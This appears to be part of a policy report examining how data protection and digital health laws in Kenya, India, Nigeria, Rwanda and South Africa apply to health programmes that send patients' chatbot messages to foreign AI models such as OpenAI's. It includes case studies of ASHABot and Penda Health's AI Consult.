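ASHABot is closer to a charity's tool, but the roles are less clear. Khushi Baby and the Microsoft researchers appear to have decided together what to collect and how to study it, which would make them joint controllers. If Microsoft also supplied computing on Khushi Baby's instructions, it would be a processor for that part. The Rajasthan government gave permission, and the welcome messages emphasised its health ministry's partnership in the project. Giving permission would not make the ministry a controller unless it also helped decide how to use the data. One ASHA trusted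 the answers because "whatever the government says is correct", so she might reasonably expect the government to be responsible if something went wrong. Ramjee and colleagues ask who is accountable for the chatbot's mistakes but do not answer the question.

When a worker uses her own ChatGPT account, her employer could argue that she acted alone. That argument is stronger if the employer had banned the practice and given her a usable alternative. If the employer had made no rules, or knew that workers relied on ChatGPT, a regulator could reasonably hold it responsible for failing to protect the data. Holding only the worker liable would do little for the patient, because ASHAs typically earn $55 to $165 a month and could not pay meaningful compensation.

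The duty of medical confidentiality usually comes with a professional licence, and a medical council can discipline a doctor who breaches it. An ASHA has no such licence, but her programme's rules may still require secrecy, data protection law may apply to what she does, and some laws bind people with or without a licence. India's HIV and AIDS (Prevention and Control) Act of 2017, for example, generally forbids anyone to disclose a person's HIV status learned in confidence without that person's informed consent. An ASHA who typed a named woman's HIV status into ChatGPT might well break this law.

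A patient who asks a consumer chatbot about herself has the least protection. She is free to reveal her own illness and takes on no legal duties by doing so, since data protection laws commonly exempt purely personal use. But confidentiality laws, including HIPAA, cover doctors and hospitals and not chatbots, according to *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review that draws partly on US law. Her main protection is ordinary data protection law, which she would have to enforce against a foreign company.

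### Checking a tool before buying it

A patient can complain only about what she knows has happened. If Neema does not know that her health worker consulted a chatbot, she cannot ask who stored the health worker's question, and a regulator may never hear about it. Even when a breach is public, one organisation may leave another to tell patients, as CarePay did after the M-TIBA theft.

During procurement, before any patient's data are at risk, a ministry can demand to know where a chatbot sends data, reject a supplier that trains on them, and put in writing who will notify patients of a breach. It also has more bargaining power than a single clinic, especially if it is buying for thousands of workers. Kenya's licensing rule for digital health services is another way to impose conditions before a service starts.

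Privacy International's *Is Your Doctor an App Now?*, published on 26 November 2026, calls for a more thorough assessment of private companies' digital health tools before public health services rely on them, covering safety, clinical effectiveness, value for money and ethics. Privacy International worked with the Indian research centre C-HELP and the British patient group Just Treatment to review how India, Indonesia, Thailand and the United Kingdom assess these tools. The countries' two main checks are medical device regulation, which sets rules for products that count as devices, and health technology assessment, which examines whether a technology is safe and effective enough for the health system to use. The study concludes that both need improvement.

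Privacy International's *Whose business is your healthcare?*, an earlier page from the same project, explains that many health apps escape the checks required of medical devices because they do not meet the legal definition of one. A chatbot that answers a health worker's questions could escape them too if its supplier presents it as a training aid. The page also cites a survey of Just Treatment's supporters in the UK. Among those who used health apps, half worried about how others might use their information, and only 17% said a clinician had discussed this with them. Supporters of a campaign group are probably more worried than most patients, but the 17% figure suggests that patients cannot rely on the person treating them to tell them about data use.

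Developers can object that a heavy assessment would keep useful tools from people who need them. The idea for ASHABot emerged in late 2023, and ASHAs were using it by May 2024. A formal review could easily have taken longer than that, and suppliers change their models so often that the approved version might have been obsolete by the time the review ended. In the meantime, some ASHAs might have taken their questions to personal ChatGPT accounts, which would be worse for patients' privacy than a supervised chatbot.

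Privacy International replies that skipping the assessment can also delay care, because a tool that doesn't work wastes time and money that could have gone to effective treatment. It also accepts that some apps may not need a full medical-device assessment. Its reply answers only part of the objection, since a slow review of a good tool still delays care. No one appears to have measured whether stricter assessment leads to fewer leaks.

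The ASHABot project suggests that a check can be useful and quick. During a pilot of about three months, field workers reviewed 374 answers and marked 13 as inaccurate, and doctors separately rated samples for accuracy. The team fixed translation errors before ASHAs began using the chatbot. The team could also have checked privacy during the pilot by counting the test questions that contained a name and listing everyone who could open the logs.

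A ministry could allow a small pilot after a short review and require a fuller one before expanding it to thousands of workers. The supplier should have to report any change of model, host or data use, so that the ministry can repeat only the affected part of the review. The contract should bar the supplier from training on workers' questions and bar supervisors from using those questions to judge individual workers. It should also give workers a separate way to report a dangerous mistake, so that an ASHA who has mixed up two babies' vaccines can get help without relying on the chatbot or risking a reprimand.

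## Does Kenyan law let patient messages go to a foreign AI model?

Kenyan law does not clearly settle whether Neema's programme may send her message about bleeding and HIV to OpenAI's model in the United States. The Data Protection Act allows it if she gives valid consent and the programme arranges safeguards. But section 47 of a later law, the *Digital Health Act* (2023), may forbid the transfer even if she consents. The section is a single sentence that lawyers can read in two ways. The programme has to comply with both Acts, and breaking either can be a crime.

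### Who may run the service, and on what terms

Section 41 of the Digital Health Act, in force since November 2023, requires anyone offering care by phone or online to be a licensed healthcare provider or a health facility licensed to offer e-health services. Foreign providers and facilities qualify if Kenya recognises their licences. A charity that only runs a chatbot is neither, so Neema's programme would need its own licence or to work under a licensed clinic. OpenAI has no healthcare licence either. If a licensed clinic is responsible for the service, OpenAI is probably just the supplier of a tool, although the Act does not address this situation.

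Section 31 requires a healthcare provider to obtain consent before it processes sensitive personal data, and the patient may withdraw that consent at any time by notifying the provider. There are exceptions for public health work and other legal duties, but no general exception for emergencies. Neema's message is a request for help, so the programme can reasonably treat it as consent for a nurse to read and answer it. The message is much weaker evidence that she agreed to an American company receiving it.

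If Neema were 16, a parent or guardian would have to act for her under section 32, and section 43 separately requires parental consent for any e-health service involving a minor. The Data Protection Act may exempt child counselling services, but the Digital Health Act has no equivalent exemption, so a youth chatbot that relied on the exemption could still break the Digital Health Act.

The programme should also be careful about promising to delete messages. The Act provides for data controllers to send patient records to national and county health data banks, and the national system must keep its records for at least 20 years. If Neema's record reaches the national system, the programme can delete its own copy after 90 days, but the government would still have to keep its copy.

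Section 35 makes it an offence to lose health data or to share sensitive personal data with an unauthorised party. The general maximum penalty is a fine of one million shillings (under $10,000), 15 years in prison, or both. For sensitive personal data such as Neema's, the Data Protection Act sets the penalties instead, with a maximum fine of three million shillings and a maximum prison term of ten years. Breaking a section of the Act that has no penalty of its own can bring a fine of up to one million shillings or two years in prison.

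In April 2025 the health minister added a certification requirement through the *Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations* (2025). A healthcare provider may not use a digital health tool to deliver care unless the Digital Health Agency, which runs the national health information system, has certified it. To apply, the supplier must submit an impact assessment and a cybersecurity report and pay 20,000 shillings. Testing costs another 50,000 shillings for a mobile health tool or 250,000 for telemedicine. A certificate lasts two years. The supplier must report any change that affects how the tool works or how secure it is, and the Agency then audits the tool again. Switching to a newer LLM would probably count as one of these changes.

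A second set of rules, the *Digital Health (Data Exchange Component) Regulations* (2025), requires telemedicine providers to use certified tools. It also controls which tools may connect to the national system. Neither set has an explicit rule on AI models or hosting abroad.

### Two readings of section 47

Under section 47, personal health information "may only be shared" with a person outside Kenya for health tourism, which the Act defines as a patient travelling across a border for medical treatment. Neema is not travelling for treatment, so her case does not meet this condition.

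On the broad reading, this is a general ban. A company is a person in law, and the Act's definition of personal health information includes what patients tell a service. Sending Neema's message to OpenAI would therefore be illegal, even with her consent, a strong contract and perfect security. The section's wording supports this reading, since it contains "only" and no exceptions. One of the Act's guiding principles is that health data is a strategic national asset, which fits a wish to keep it in the country. Courts also commonly prefer the later, more specific law when two laws conflict, and the Digital Health Act is later and more specific than the Data Protection Act.

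On the narrow reading, section 47 applies only to health tourism, because it is in the part of the Act with that title. If a Nairobi hospital sent a heart patient's file to a surgeon in India, the section would stop it from also selling the file to a foreign marketing company. It would not apply to a patient who stays at home and asks a chatbot a question. Sending that patient's message abroad would fall under the ordinary rules of the Data Protection Act.

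The narrow reading's weakness is that it adds words Parliament did not write, such as "under this Part". But the section's placement in the part on health tourism does not look like a late mistake, because the clause on disclosure outside Kenya was already in that part of the National Assembly's *Digital Health Bill* (2023).

### Which reading fits the rest of the Act?

The best argument against a general ban comes from section 41, which allows doctors and facilities licensed abroad to provide e-health services, including telemedicine (care given at a distance). A doctor in India who advises a patient in Mombasa by video has to receive information about the patient's health, and this isn't health tourism, because the patient stays in Kenya. A general ban would keep foreign doctors from getting the information they need to provide the remote care that Parliament has allowed. A supporter of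 the ban could reply that these doctors may still practise while they are in Kenya, but section 41 would then permit very little.

Section 46, the only other section in the health tourism part, supports the same reading. It requires organisations that send specimens, tissues or medical images abroad to keep the patient's information confidential, and it has extra rules for health research and post-mortems. Neither research nor a post-mortem is health tourism, so Parliament evidently expected some health information to leave Kenya for other reasons. But section 46 could be a limited exception for specimens and images, with section 47 banning everything else.

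Section 3(h) lists the safe transfer of identifiable health data between health facilities "within and outside Kenya" among the Act's aims. This shows that Parliament did not oppose all transfers, but the aim fits both readings, because patients who travel for treatment need their files to move between hospitals. OpenAI is also not a health facility, so the aim does not cover sending data to it.

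Section 61 requires anyone who processes personal data under the Act to also comply with the Data Protection Act. Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that the Data Protection Act's detailed transfer rules would rarely apply in healthcare if almost every transfer were illegal. But complying with one law does not excuse breaking another. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026) advises that health insurers must follow both Acts, their regulations and both regulators' guidelines.

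The 2025 regulations do not resolve the matter. Their main rule on sending records abroad is clearly meant for patients who seek care outside Kenya. The Agency gives such a patient a password-protected link to her own record, which expires and can be opened only a limited number of times. The rules on security and backups require encryption and a secure location but do not mention a country. If the minister had understood section 47 as a general ban, those rules might well have required servers in Kenya.

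A general ban would also cover much more than AI. The programme's WhatsApp replies to Neema pass through Meta's data centres abroad, so a nurse who typed "take your HIV medicine as usual" would probably be breaking the law. A hospital that kept its records on a foreign cloud probably would be too. Parliament could pass a rule that strict, but because breaking it is a crime, a court would want to be sure that Parliament meant to criminalise so much ordinary practice.

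Overall, the narrow reading fits the Act better. However, a programme cannot safely rely on it without written confirmation, because a judge who started from the plain words of section 47 could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

### What the Data Protection Act would still require

Even if section 47 does not apply, section 49 of the Data Protection Act allows sensitive data, including health data, to be processed outside Kenya only with the person's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards. The ODPC repeats this in its *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026), which also treats using cloud servers abroad as a transfer. A company sending ordinary customer data can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent, but Neema's programme cannot because it sends health data.

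The details are in the *Data Protection (General) Regulations*, in force since January 2022, and in the ODPC's guidance.

| Requirement | What Neema's programme would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Submit it to the ODPC 60 days before starting. If the ODPC does not respond in that time, the regulations treat the assessment as approved | Silence from the ODPC does not decide what section 47 means |
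| Contract | Bind OpenAI to follow the programme's instructions, name the countries involved and secure a right to check OpenAI's systems | OpenAI normally offers standard terms |
| Consent | Explain the transfer and its risks, and let Neema refuse | She may have no equally good alternative |
| Copy in Kenya | Keep the main database, or at least one copy, in a Kenyan data centre | Someone has to secure that copy |
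| Record of transfers | Log the time, recipient, reason and type of data | A service with 10,000 messages a day has to automate this |

Consent is probably the hardest of these to satisfy. The regulations do not treat consent as free if the patient cannot refuse "without detriment", or if consent is a non-negotiable part of the terms. If Neema has to wait until tomorrow for a nurse because she refused to let OpenAI see her message, a regulator could well call that a detriment. Her consent would then be invalid and the transfer illegal, even on the narrow reading of section 47. The programme could solve this by employing enough nurses that patients who refuse get an answer almost as quickly as they would from the chatbot. The regulations allow the programme to explain the choice by voice or video, which suits patients who cannot read.

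The rules on safeguards are hard for an American supplier to meet. Under the regulations, a country counts as safe if it has ratified the African Union's data protection convention, which the United States cannot join, or has a reciprocal data protection agreement with Kenya. Otherwise the programme needs a binding contract, or its own assessment that the safeguards are adequate. The ODPC wants transfer contracts to give the Kenyan organisation unlimited access to verify the recipient's data protection systems. A maternal health charity is unlikely to get such access from OpenAI. The guidance also forbids the recipient from passing data on for its own purposes, such as product improvement, and makes it fully liable for its subcontractors.

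Kenya's data localisation rule covers primary and secondary healthcare. It requires an organisation either to process the data in Kenya or to store at least one copy there. The ODPC gives the example of a hospital that keeps electronic records on servers in another country, which can comply by maintaining an up-to-date copy in Kenya. A local copy makes the data easier for Kenyan authorities and patients to reach, but it also increases the privacy risk, because the foreign copy remains and either one could be stolen.

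The hospital example also bears on section 47, because the ODPC could hardly have approved of patient records on foreign servers if it believed that the law banned them. However, the guidance does not mention the Digital Health Act, which a different regulator administers. The example is evidence of the ODPC's view, but it does not settle the question.

Because Neema is bleeding, the programme may not have time to ask for her consent. The regulations exempt processing from much of the Data Protection Act when it is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life or health. This could justify a nurse opening her file at once, but it would be difficult to argue that sending her message to an American model was necessary when a nurse in Kenya could read it. The exemption also does not apply to section 47. The software that checks incoming messages for emergencies should therefore run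 in Kenya.

### Does removing names take a message outside the law?

Section 47 covers information about an individual, which the Act defines as an identified or identifiable person. It therefore doesn't cover truly anonymous text, and neither does the Data Protection Act. But Kenya's health laws use "de-identified" in two different ways.

The Digital Health Act defines de-identification as removing or hiding personal details so that nobody can identify the person from what remains. It uses a separate term, pseudo-anonymisation, for data that someone can still connect to a person using extra information kept elsewhere. The 2025 health information regulations, however, define "de-identified" in almost the same words the Act uses for pseudo-anonymisation.

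Suppose the programme replaces Neema's phone number with a code, sends her first message to OpenAI, and keeps the list that matches codes to numbers so that it can deliver the answer. Her message is now de-identified under the regulations but not under the Act, because the programme can still tell whose it is. OpenAI cannot tell, at least from a message that mentions only pregnancy, HIV and bleeding. The programme could argue that the law should judge the text by what the recipient can do with it, and that the Act puts pseudo-anonymised records in a different category from sensitive personal ones. But section 47 does not refer to those categories, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the section still applies.

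Her second message, which gives her age, her village and her husband's job, would not count as anonymised under any test. The ODPC describes anonymisation as removing anything that would let "anyone reading the record" identify the person, and a neighbour from Kisimani would quickly recognise her. De-identification tools also miss some details.

A better approach is for software in Kenya to write a new, general question and send only that, for example "What should a woman with HIV do about bleeding in pregnancy?" This question relates to no particular person. The model would not receive details that might matter, so a nurse or the programme's own software would have to adapt the answer to Neema.

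| What leaves Kenya | If section 47 is a general ban | If section 47 covers only health tourism |
|---|---|---|
| Neema's message and phone number, sent to OpenAI | Illegal | Legal with valid consent and safeguards |
| Her message with a code instead of the number | Probably illegal | Probably needs the same consent and safeguards |
| A general question written by software in Kenya | Probably legal | Probably legal without consent to a transfer |
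| The programme's health advice to her, sent through WhatsApp | Probably illegal | Legal with valid consent and safeguards |
| Nothing, because the model and everyone with access are in Kenya | Legal as far as section 47 is concerned | Legal as far as the transfer rules are concerned |

The last row depends on whether a programme can afford to run a good enough model on a server it controls. The General Regulations also let Neema ask an organisation to handle her data under a pseudonym, so that others do not learn that she uses a health service. The organisation may agree if this is in her interests, but it does not have to.

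### The AI Consult study

Kenyan health services have begun using foreign AI models without waiting for a ruling on whether the law allows it. In 2025 the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi, and Kenya's health ministry and the Digital Health Agency approved it.

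AI Consult sent text from the clinicians' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model through an API. These notes describe a patient's symptoms, test results, diagnosis and treatment, often in more detail than a patient would type into a chatbot. Each warning had to appear in the right patient's record, so Penda had to keep the link between the notes and the patient. Even if a note contained no name when it reached OpenAI, it would have been pseudo-anonymised under the Act, not anonymous.

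A clinician decided what to do with each warning, which was the main safeguard for patients' health but did not protect their confidentiality. Confidentiality depended on what Penda removed from the notes and on OpenAI's terms for business customers, which by default exclude training on customers' text.

The approval is the best available sign that the Digital Health Agency does not regard every use of a foreign model as illegal. The Agency may have approved the study because it reads section 47 narrowly, because it thought the notes were sufficiently de-identified, or because it treated the study as research and did not examine section 47 at all. The approval also covers only one study and does not set a rule for every service.

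Neema's programme would have a weaker case than Penda did. Penda is a licensed provider, its patients were in the clinic where staff could explain things, and a clinician saw the model's output first. Neema would be alone with her phone, writing in her own words, including whatever she chose to reveal about her family.

The programme could use the certification process to get an answer. The impact assessment it must submit to the Agency has to describe where the data will be stored and where they could go. The programme could name OpenAI and the United States in that document and ask the Agency to state in writing whether section 47 applies. A favourable reply would not bind a court, but it would make a prosecution much less likely. The programme should also ask the ODPC, because each regulator enforces a different Act.

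### The court case over the Kenya–US health agreement

The best-known Kenyan lawsuit about sending health data abroad concerns a five-year health agreement with the United States, signed in December 2025, and an accompanying data-sharing agreement. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) values the deal at $1.6 billion. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) gives a higher figure, which probably includes Kenya's own contribution.

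The Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged the deal, partly because they feared that medical data would go abroad and cause permanent harm. COFEK argued that once the data had left, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall them or control how foreigners used them. The same is largely true of a patient's message to a chatbot. If OpenAI kept Neema's message longer than it had promised, the ODPC could order the Kenyan programme to stop using the service, but it would struggle to make OpenAI, an American company, delete the message.

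On 19 December 2025 the High Court issued temporary orders that held up the programme. Three judges of the Court of Appeal lifted them in October 2026. allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports that the judges found the public interest in keeping essential healthcare running outweighed the risks of letting the deal proceed while the case continued. They were particularly concerned about patients who depended on the deal for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment. The ruling was interim and did not establish that the data sharing was lawful.

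On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both agreements unconstitutional. According to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework* (2026), she found that the process leading to them had breached Article 10 of the Constitution, which sets out national values including public participation. Xinhua reports that she nullified the deal with immediate effect.

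That reason concerns how the government made the agreements, not whether health data may ever leave Kenya. A ruling on that ground does not settle which reading of section 47 is correct, whether de-identified text is personal health information, or what a clinic may send to an AI company under an ordinary contract. It does not ban foreign models, and a campaigner who wants such a ban would need to bring a different case.

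The ruling matters more for a health ministry, because Article 10 binds public bodies when they make policy. A ministry that signed a national contract to send patients' questions to a foreign AI company could face a similar challenge. It would be in a much stronger position if it had published the terms and consulted patients before signing.

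## How do India, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa regulate the same service?

India, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa all leave some lawful way to use a foreign model. None has a rule like section 47 of Kenya's Digital Health Act, which may ban sending a patient's message abroad even if she agrees. In India, a programme mainly has to tell patients how it uses their data, while in Rwanda it needs certificates from the national cybersecurity authority before it starts.

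Suppose Neema's programme opens the same service in each country. Women write on WhatsApp, OpenAI's model in the United States drafts the answers, and nurses take over urgent cases. Meta and OpenAI keep copies for up to 30 days, and the programme keeps its own for 90.

### India: no special class for health data

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in August 2023, but the duties that matter most to patients are not yet in force. The government published the rules under the Act on 13 November 2025. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, the rules on the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, took effect at once. Those on consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties start 18 months after publication, in May 2027, according to Taxmann's *India's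 DPDP Act and Rules 2025*. IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* reports that the minister in charge wants to shorten this period, so a programme should check the date before relying on it.

Until then, rules from 2011 under the Information Technology Act apply. They class medical records and health conditions as sensitive and require written consent, which can be electronic. A company may send such data abroad if the recipient protects it equally well and either the patient has agreed or a contract with her makes the transfer necessary. These rules bind businesses and professionals, so a charity could argue that they don't cover it.

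India's new data protection Act has no separate category for sensitive data, so a woman's HIV status will have the same basic protection as her delivery address. One argument for this is that ordinary data can be just as revealing. An address at a women's shelter, for example, may endanger someone more than a diagnosis. But the Act gives a programme no extra reason to be careful with a diagnosis, except that the Board may consider the type of data when it sets a fine. For HIV, a 2017 Act adds some protection by restricting disclosure of a person's status and requiring whoever discloses it to record the person's informed consent in writing.

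Consent under the new Act must be free, specific, informed and unconditional. The programme must give a notice listing the data it collects and the purposes, and offer it in English or any of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution. Assamese, Bengali and Hindi are among them, but Rajasthani is not. The Act does not require a spoken version for women who cannot read.

The programme may not need consent. The Act also lets an organisation use personal data without consent to respond to a medical emergency, or when a person has volunteered the data for a particular purpose and has not objected to its use. A woman who texts a question about bleeding has volunteered it to get an answer. The programme could argue that OpenAI merely helps it to answer, and that it therefore doesn't have to send her the formal notice. Skipping the notice would be convenient in an emergency, but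 if the argument succeeds for routine questions, many women will never learn that an American company handled their messages.

The rules also require organisations to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, so that the government can obtain them for purposes such as national security. The programme's policy of deleting everything after 90 days would probably break this requirement.

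India's data-protection law treats anyone under 18 as a child and requires the programme to get a parent's verifiable consent to use the child's data. Clinics and health professionals are exempt when they use the data only to provide health services the child needs. A clinic's chatbot could therefore answer a pregnant 16-year-old without her parents knowing, but a charity with no clinicians probably could not. The conversation may not stay confidential from the police, because India's law on sexual offences against children treats sex with anyone under 18 as an offence and requires people who know of one to report it.

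India's Act allows data transfers to any country the government has not restricted. The government can also impose conditions on making data available to foreign states, and it can order large organisations it designates as "significant" to keep specified data in India.

India's medical regulations are stricter. The Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines, and reserve both for registered doctors. The rule is aimed at platforms that connect patients with doctors, so a nurse-led information service may fall outside it. A programme in Jaipur should still have a clinician approve any advice that goes beyond general information.

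### Nigeria: a medical exception, with paperwork

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 treats health status as sensitive. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, the regulator, issued a detailed directive in 2025. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria* explains that the Act and the directive now form the complete framework because a 2019 regulation no longer applies. A programme that copied its privacy policy from a Nigerian template a few years ago probably has to rewrite it.

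Under Nigerian law, the grounds for using health data include consent and medical care provided by, or under the responsibility of, a professional who owes a duty of confidentiality. Neema's programme could rely on the medical care ground to answer questions because it employs nurses, but a start-up with no clinicians could not. The same exception removes the need for parental consent for under-18s. This makes Nigerian law more useful than Kenyan law to a frightened teenager, provided that a nurse is really responsible for the service.

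Nigeria's directive took effect on 19 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission's General Application and Implementation Directive* lists three ways to send data abroad: a decision that the destination protects data adequately, an approved legal instrument such as a contract, or another basis in the Act, such as consent from a person who has been told the risks. For a service with thousands of patients, a contract with OpenAI is safer than consent alone, because a patient can withdraw consent at any time.

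The programme would also have to assess the risks before it starts. Afriwise's *Key Updates from the Nigeria Data Protection Act* reproduces the directive's list of activities that require an assessment. The list includes healthcare, software for communicating with people, and cross-border transfers, and the chatbot involves all three. The directive also has special protections for vulnerable people.

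Some of the law is still unsettled. Participants at Nigeria's National Privacy Summit at the start of 2026 called for clearer law on international data flows and a legal framework for high-impact AI, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly update on privacy in Africa* (2026).

A programme could easily miss an additional duty in Nigeria's National Health Act of 2014, which makes information about patients of health establishments confidential. Disclosing it generally requires the patient's written consent, but health workers may share it in the ordinary course of their duties if this is in her interest. A clinic could argue that this exception covers the chatbot, but sharing messages to train a model would be much harder to defend. South Africa's National Health Act of 2003 has almost the same rule.

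A government-run chatbot would face an additional limit, because guidelines from Nigeria's information technology agency call for government data to stay on servers in the country.

### South Africa: permission may have to come first

South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013), known as POPIA, generally prohibits using information about someone's health or sex life, with a range of exceptions, according to Fasken's *Health data under the microscope* (2026). One exception is consent. Another covers health professionals and facilities that need the information to treat or care for the patient, as long as they are bound to secrecy. A clinic could use this second exception for the chatbot, but a charity without clinicians would normally need consent.

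On 6 March 2026, South Africa's Information Regulator issued special rules on health information. The *Regulations under section 112(2)(c) of the Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2026) apply to insurers, medical schemes, employers, pension funds and similar bodies, not to clinics or chatbots as such. They would matter if a medical scheme offered the chatbot to its members. Even then, they mostly repeat the Act (POPIA) because, as IT-Online reported, the final version dropped the draft's provisions on security standards and on keeping and destroying records.

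POPIA allows a transfer abroad if the recipient is subject to a law or binding agreement that provides adequate protection, or if the patient consents. It also allows a transfer for the patient's benefit when getting her consent is impractical and she would probably agree, which could cover a woman who is bleeding and has stopped replying.

A separate rule, section 57, may require the regulator's approval ("prior authorisation") before the programme sends its first message. It applies to health information sent to "a third party in a foreign country that does not provide" adequate protection. In the text published by ICT Policy Africa, the word "that" could refer to the country or to the third party. If it refers to the country, the programme probably needs approval, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. If it refers to the third party, a strong contract with OpenAI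 might be enough. The 2026 regulations do not settle this because, as IT-Online pointed out, they do not mention prior authorisation.

A cautious programme would apply for prior authorisation. In its *Revised Guidance Note on applications for Prior Authorisation* (2020), South Africa's Information Regulator tells applicants to answer every question on the form as thoroughly as possible. The regulator has four weeks to decide whether to investigate in detail and, if it does, up to 13 more weeks to finish. The programme may not begin the transfer while it waits for a decision. It needs approval only once unless it departs from what the regulator authorised, and changing the model provider might count as a departure.

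South African law is unusually favourable to teenagers. POPIA defines a child as someone under 18 who is not legally competent to decide a matter concerning herself without help. Under the Children's Act, a girl can obtain contraceptives from the age of 12 without her parents' consent, so arguably she should also be able to ask a chatbot how to use them without their permission. This argument is good but untested, and POPIA doesn't say explicitly that competence in one matter is enough.

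### Rwanda: storage abroad needs a certificate

Rwanda's Law 058/2021, published in the Official Gazette of Rwanda (2021), has the clearest localisation rule of the four. Article 50 requires controllers and processors to store personal data in Rwanda unless they hold a certificate from the National Cyber Security Authority (NCSA) that authorises storage elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-day logs are stored abroad, and so are Meta's copies of WhatsApp messages, since Meta offers no storage in Rwanda. Because of the WhatsApp copies, the programme would need the certificate even if nurses wrote every reply.

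Sending data abroad is a separate step under Article 48, which lists the regulator's authorisation, the patient's consent, and several kinds of necessity, with no "and" or "or" between them. PwC's *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* (2026) advises that an organisation needs both authorisation and consent. The text doesn't fully support this, because one kind of necessity is protecting the life of a person who cannot consent, and that provision would be useless if consent were always required. The text reads more naturally as requiring only one item on the list. But PwC's account reflects how the NCSA issues permits in practice, and a programme that relied on consent alone would be taking a serious risk.

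PwC describes three permits, which cover registration, data transfer and hosting. The transfer permit lists the recipients, purposes and countries, and the hosting permit lists the platforms. A programme that replaced OpenAI with another provider would have to notify the NCSA and perhaps apply again.

The hardest condition to meet is that data must be anonymised before transfer. Neema's first message might count as anonymous without her phone number, but her second would not, because it gives her age, village and husband's job. A WhatsApp reply cannot be anonymous to Meta, which needs the phone number to deliver it. A literal reading of the condition would therefore rule out any health service on WhatsApp. The programme should ask the NCSA in writing whether the condition applies to the messaging platform, and assume that OpenAI may receive only general questions that software in Rwanda has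 rewritten.

The law is also unclear about a chatbot run by the health ministry. The authorisation item in Article 49 does not apply to a public body's official work. This might mean that the ministry needs no authorisation, or that it must use another ground, such as the public interest. The rule on storage has no such exception.

The law also allows oral consent, which suits a service for women with little schooling, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The programme has to tell patients who receives their data, including OpenAI, and how long it keeps the data. It also has to log who opens, changes or shares a record, which would help it notice a thief using a nurse's password.

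Under Article 9, a programme that knows a user is under 16 needs a parent's consent unless the child's vital interests are at stake. A law of September 2025 gave 15-year-olds access to contraception, according to The New Times' *What Rwanda's new health law means for access to sexual reproductive services*. A 15-year-old girl may therefore be old enough to get contraception from a clinic but still need a parent's consent to ask the clinic's chatbot about it.

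### The four laws side by side

The entries for India describe the new Act and rules, whose main duties start in May 2027.

| | India | Nigeria | Rwanda | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for health data | Consent, data volunteered for a purpose, or a medical emergency; no special class | Consent, or medical care under a professional bound to secrecy | Consent, vital interests, or preventive medicine and public health | Consent, or care by a professional or facility bound to secrecy |
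| Children | Parental consent under 18; exemption for clinics and health professionals | Parental consent under 18; exception for medical care | Parental consent under 16; exception for vital interests | Parental consent under 18, unless the child can legally decide for herself |
| Transfer abroad | Allowed unless the government restricts it | Adequate protection, approved instrument, consent or another listed basis | Authorisation, and in PwC's view consent too; written contract | Adequate law or contract, consent or another listed basis; possibly prior authorisation |
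| Localisation | None in general; possible for "significant" organisations | None in the Act; separate guidelines for government data | Storage in Rwanda unless the NCSA certifies otherwise | None in POPIA |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, for "significant" organisations only | Required for this service | Required for sensitive data on a large scale and for new technologies | Required |
| Breach notice | Board and patients without delay; full report to the Board in 72 hours | Commission in 72 hours; patients immediately if the risk is high | NCSA in 48 hours, full report in 72; patients if the risk is high | Regulator and patients as soon as reasonably possible |
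| Maximum penalty | ₹2.5 billion | For major organisations, ₦10 million or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is greater | 10 years in prison and RWF 25 million; 5% of annual turnover for organisations | R10 million fine, or 10 years in prison for the gravest offences |

Article 60 of the English edition of *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy* sets a prison term of at least seven years for unlawful use of sensitive data, though a judge may impose a fine instead. PwC warns clients about the lighter penalty of one to three years for unlawful transfers in general, but a health programme should plan for the heavier one. The 5% fine could also be serious. A charity with an income of $5 million would owe $250,000 if a court counted donations as turnover.

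India's data protection law would allow the chatbot as designed, except for the 90-day deletion, but the country's medical rules may require a clinician to be responsible for the advice. Nigeria would allow it with a risk assessment, an adequate transfer contract and a nurse who is actually in charge, all of which a well-run clinic can arrange before launch. South Africa's conditions are similar, but the programme should also wait for the regulator's answer, which could take about four months. Rwanda would bar the chatbot until the NCSA had issued the permits, and even then the anonymisation condition would probably prevent the programme from sending patients' own words to OpenAI. In all four countries, a version that sends only general questions abroad would be much easier to approve.

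### What regulators have done so far

No regulator in these countries is known to have penalised anyone over a health chatbot. South Africa has the most relevant enforcement record. In 2023 its Information Regulator ordered Dis-Chem, a pharmacy chain, to improve its security and its contracts with suppliers, after a breach at one supplier exposed contact details of more than 3.6 million people. The regulator also fined Lancet Laboratories, a pathology company, R100,000 over its handling of data breaches. The fine was small for a large company, but a chatbot programme could easily repeat the failures in both cases.

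South Africa's regulator also enforces the country's access-to-information law and has a heavy caseload. In April 2026 it went to court to fine Blouberg municipality, according to its *Media Statements*. It has also been litigating in the Gauteng High Court over newspapers' publication of school exam results, according to Lifestyle and Tech's *South Africa data protection* (2026). The compliance vendor Metatrans Corp reports that health is one of five priority sectors for the regulator's assessments in 2026/27. Courts have given little guidance. One of two notable POPIA decisions in 2025 involved the hospital group Netcare, but Werksmans explains that it concerned surveillance footage.

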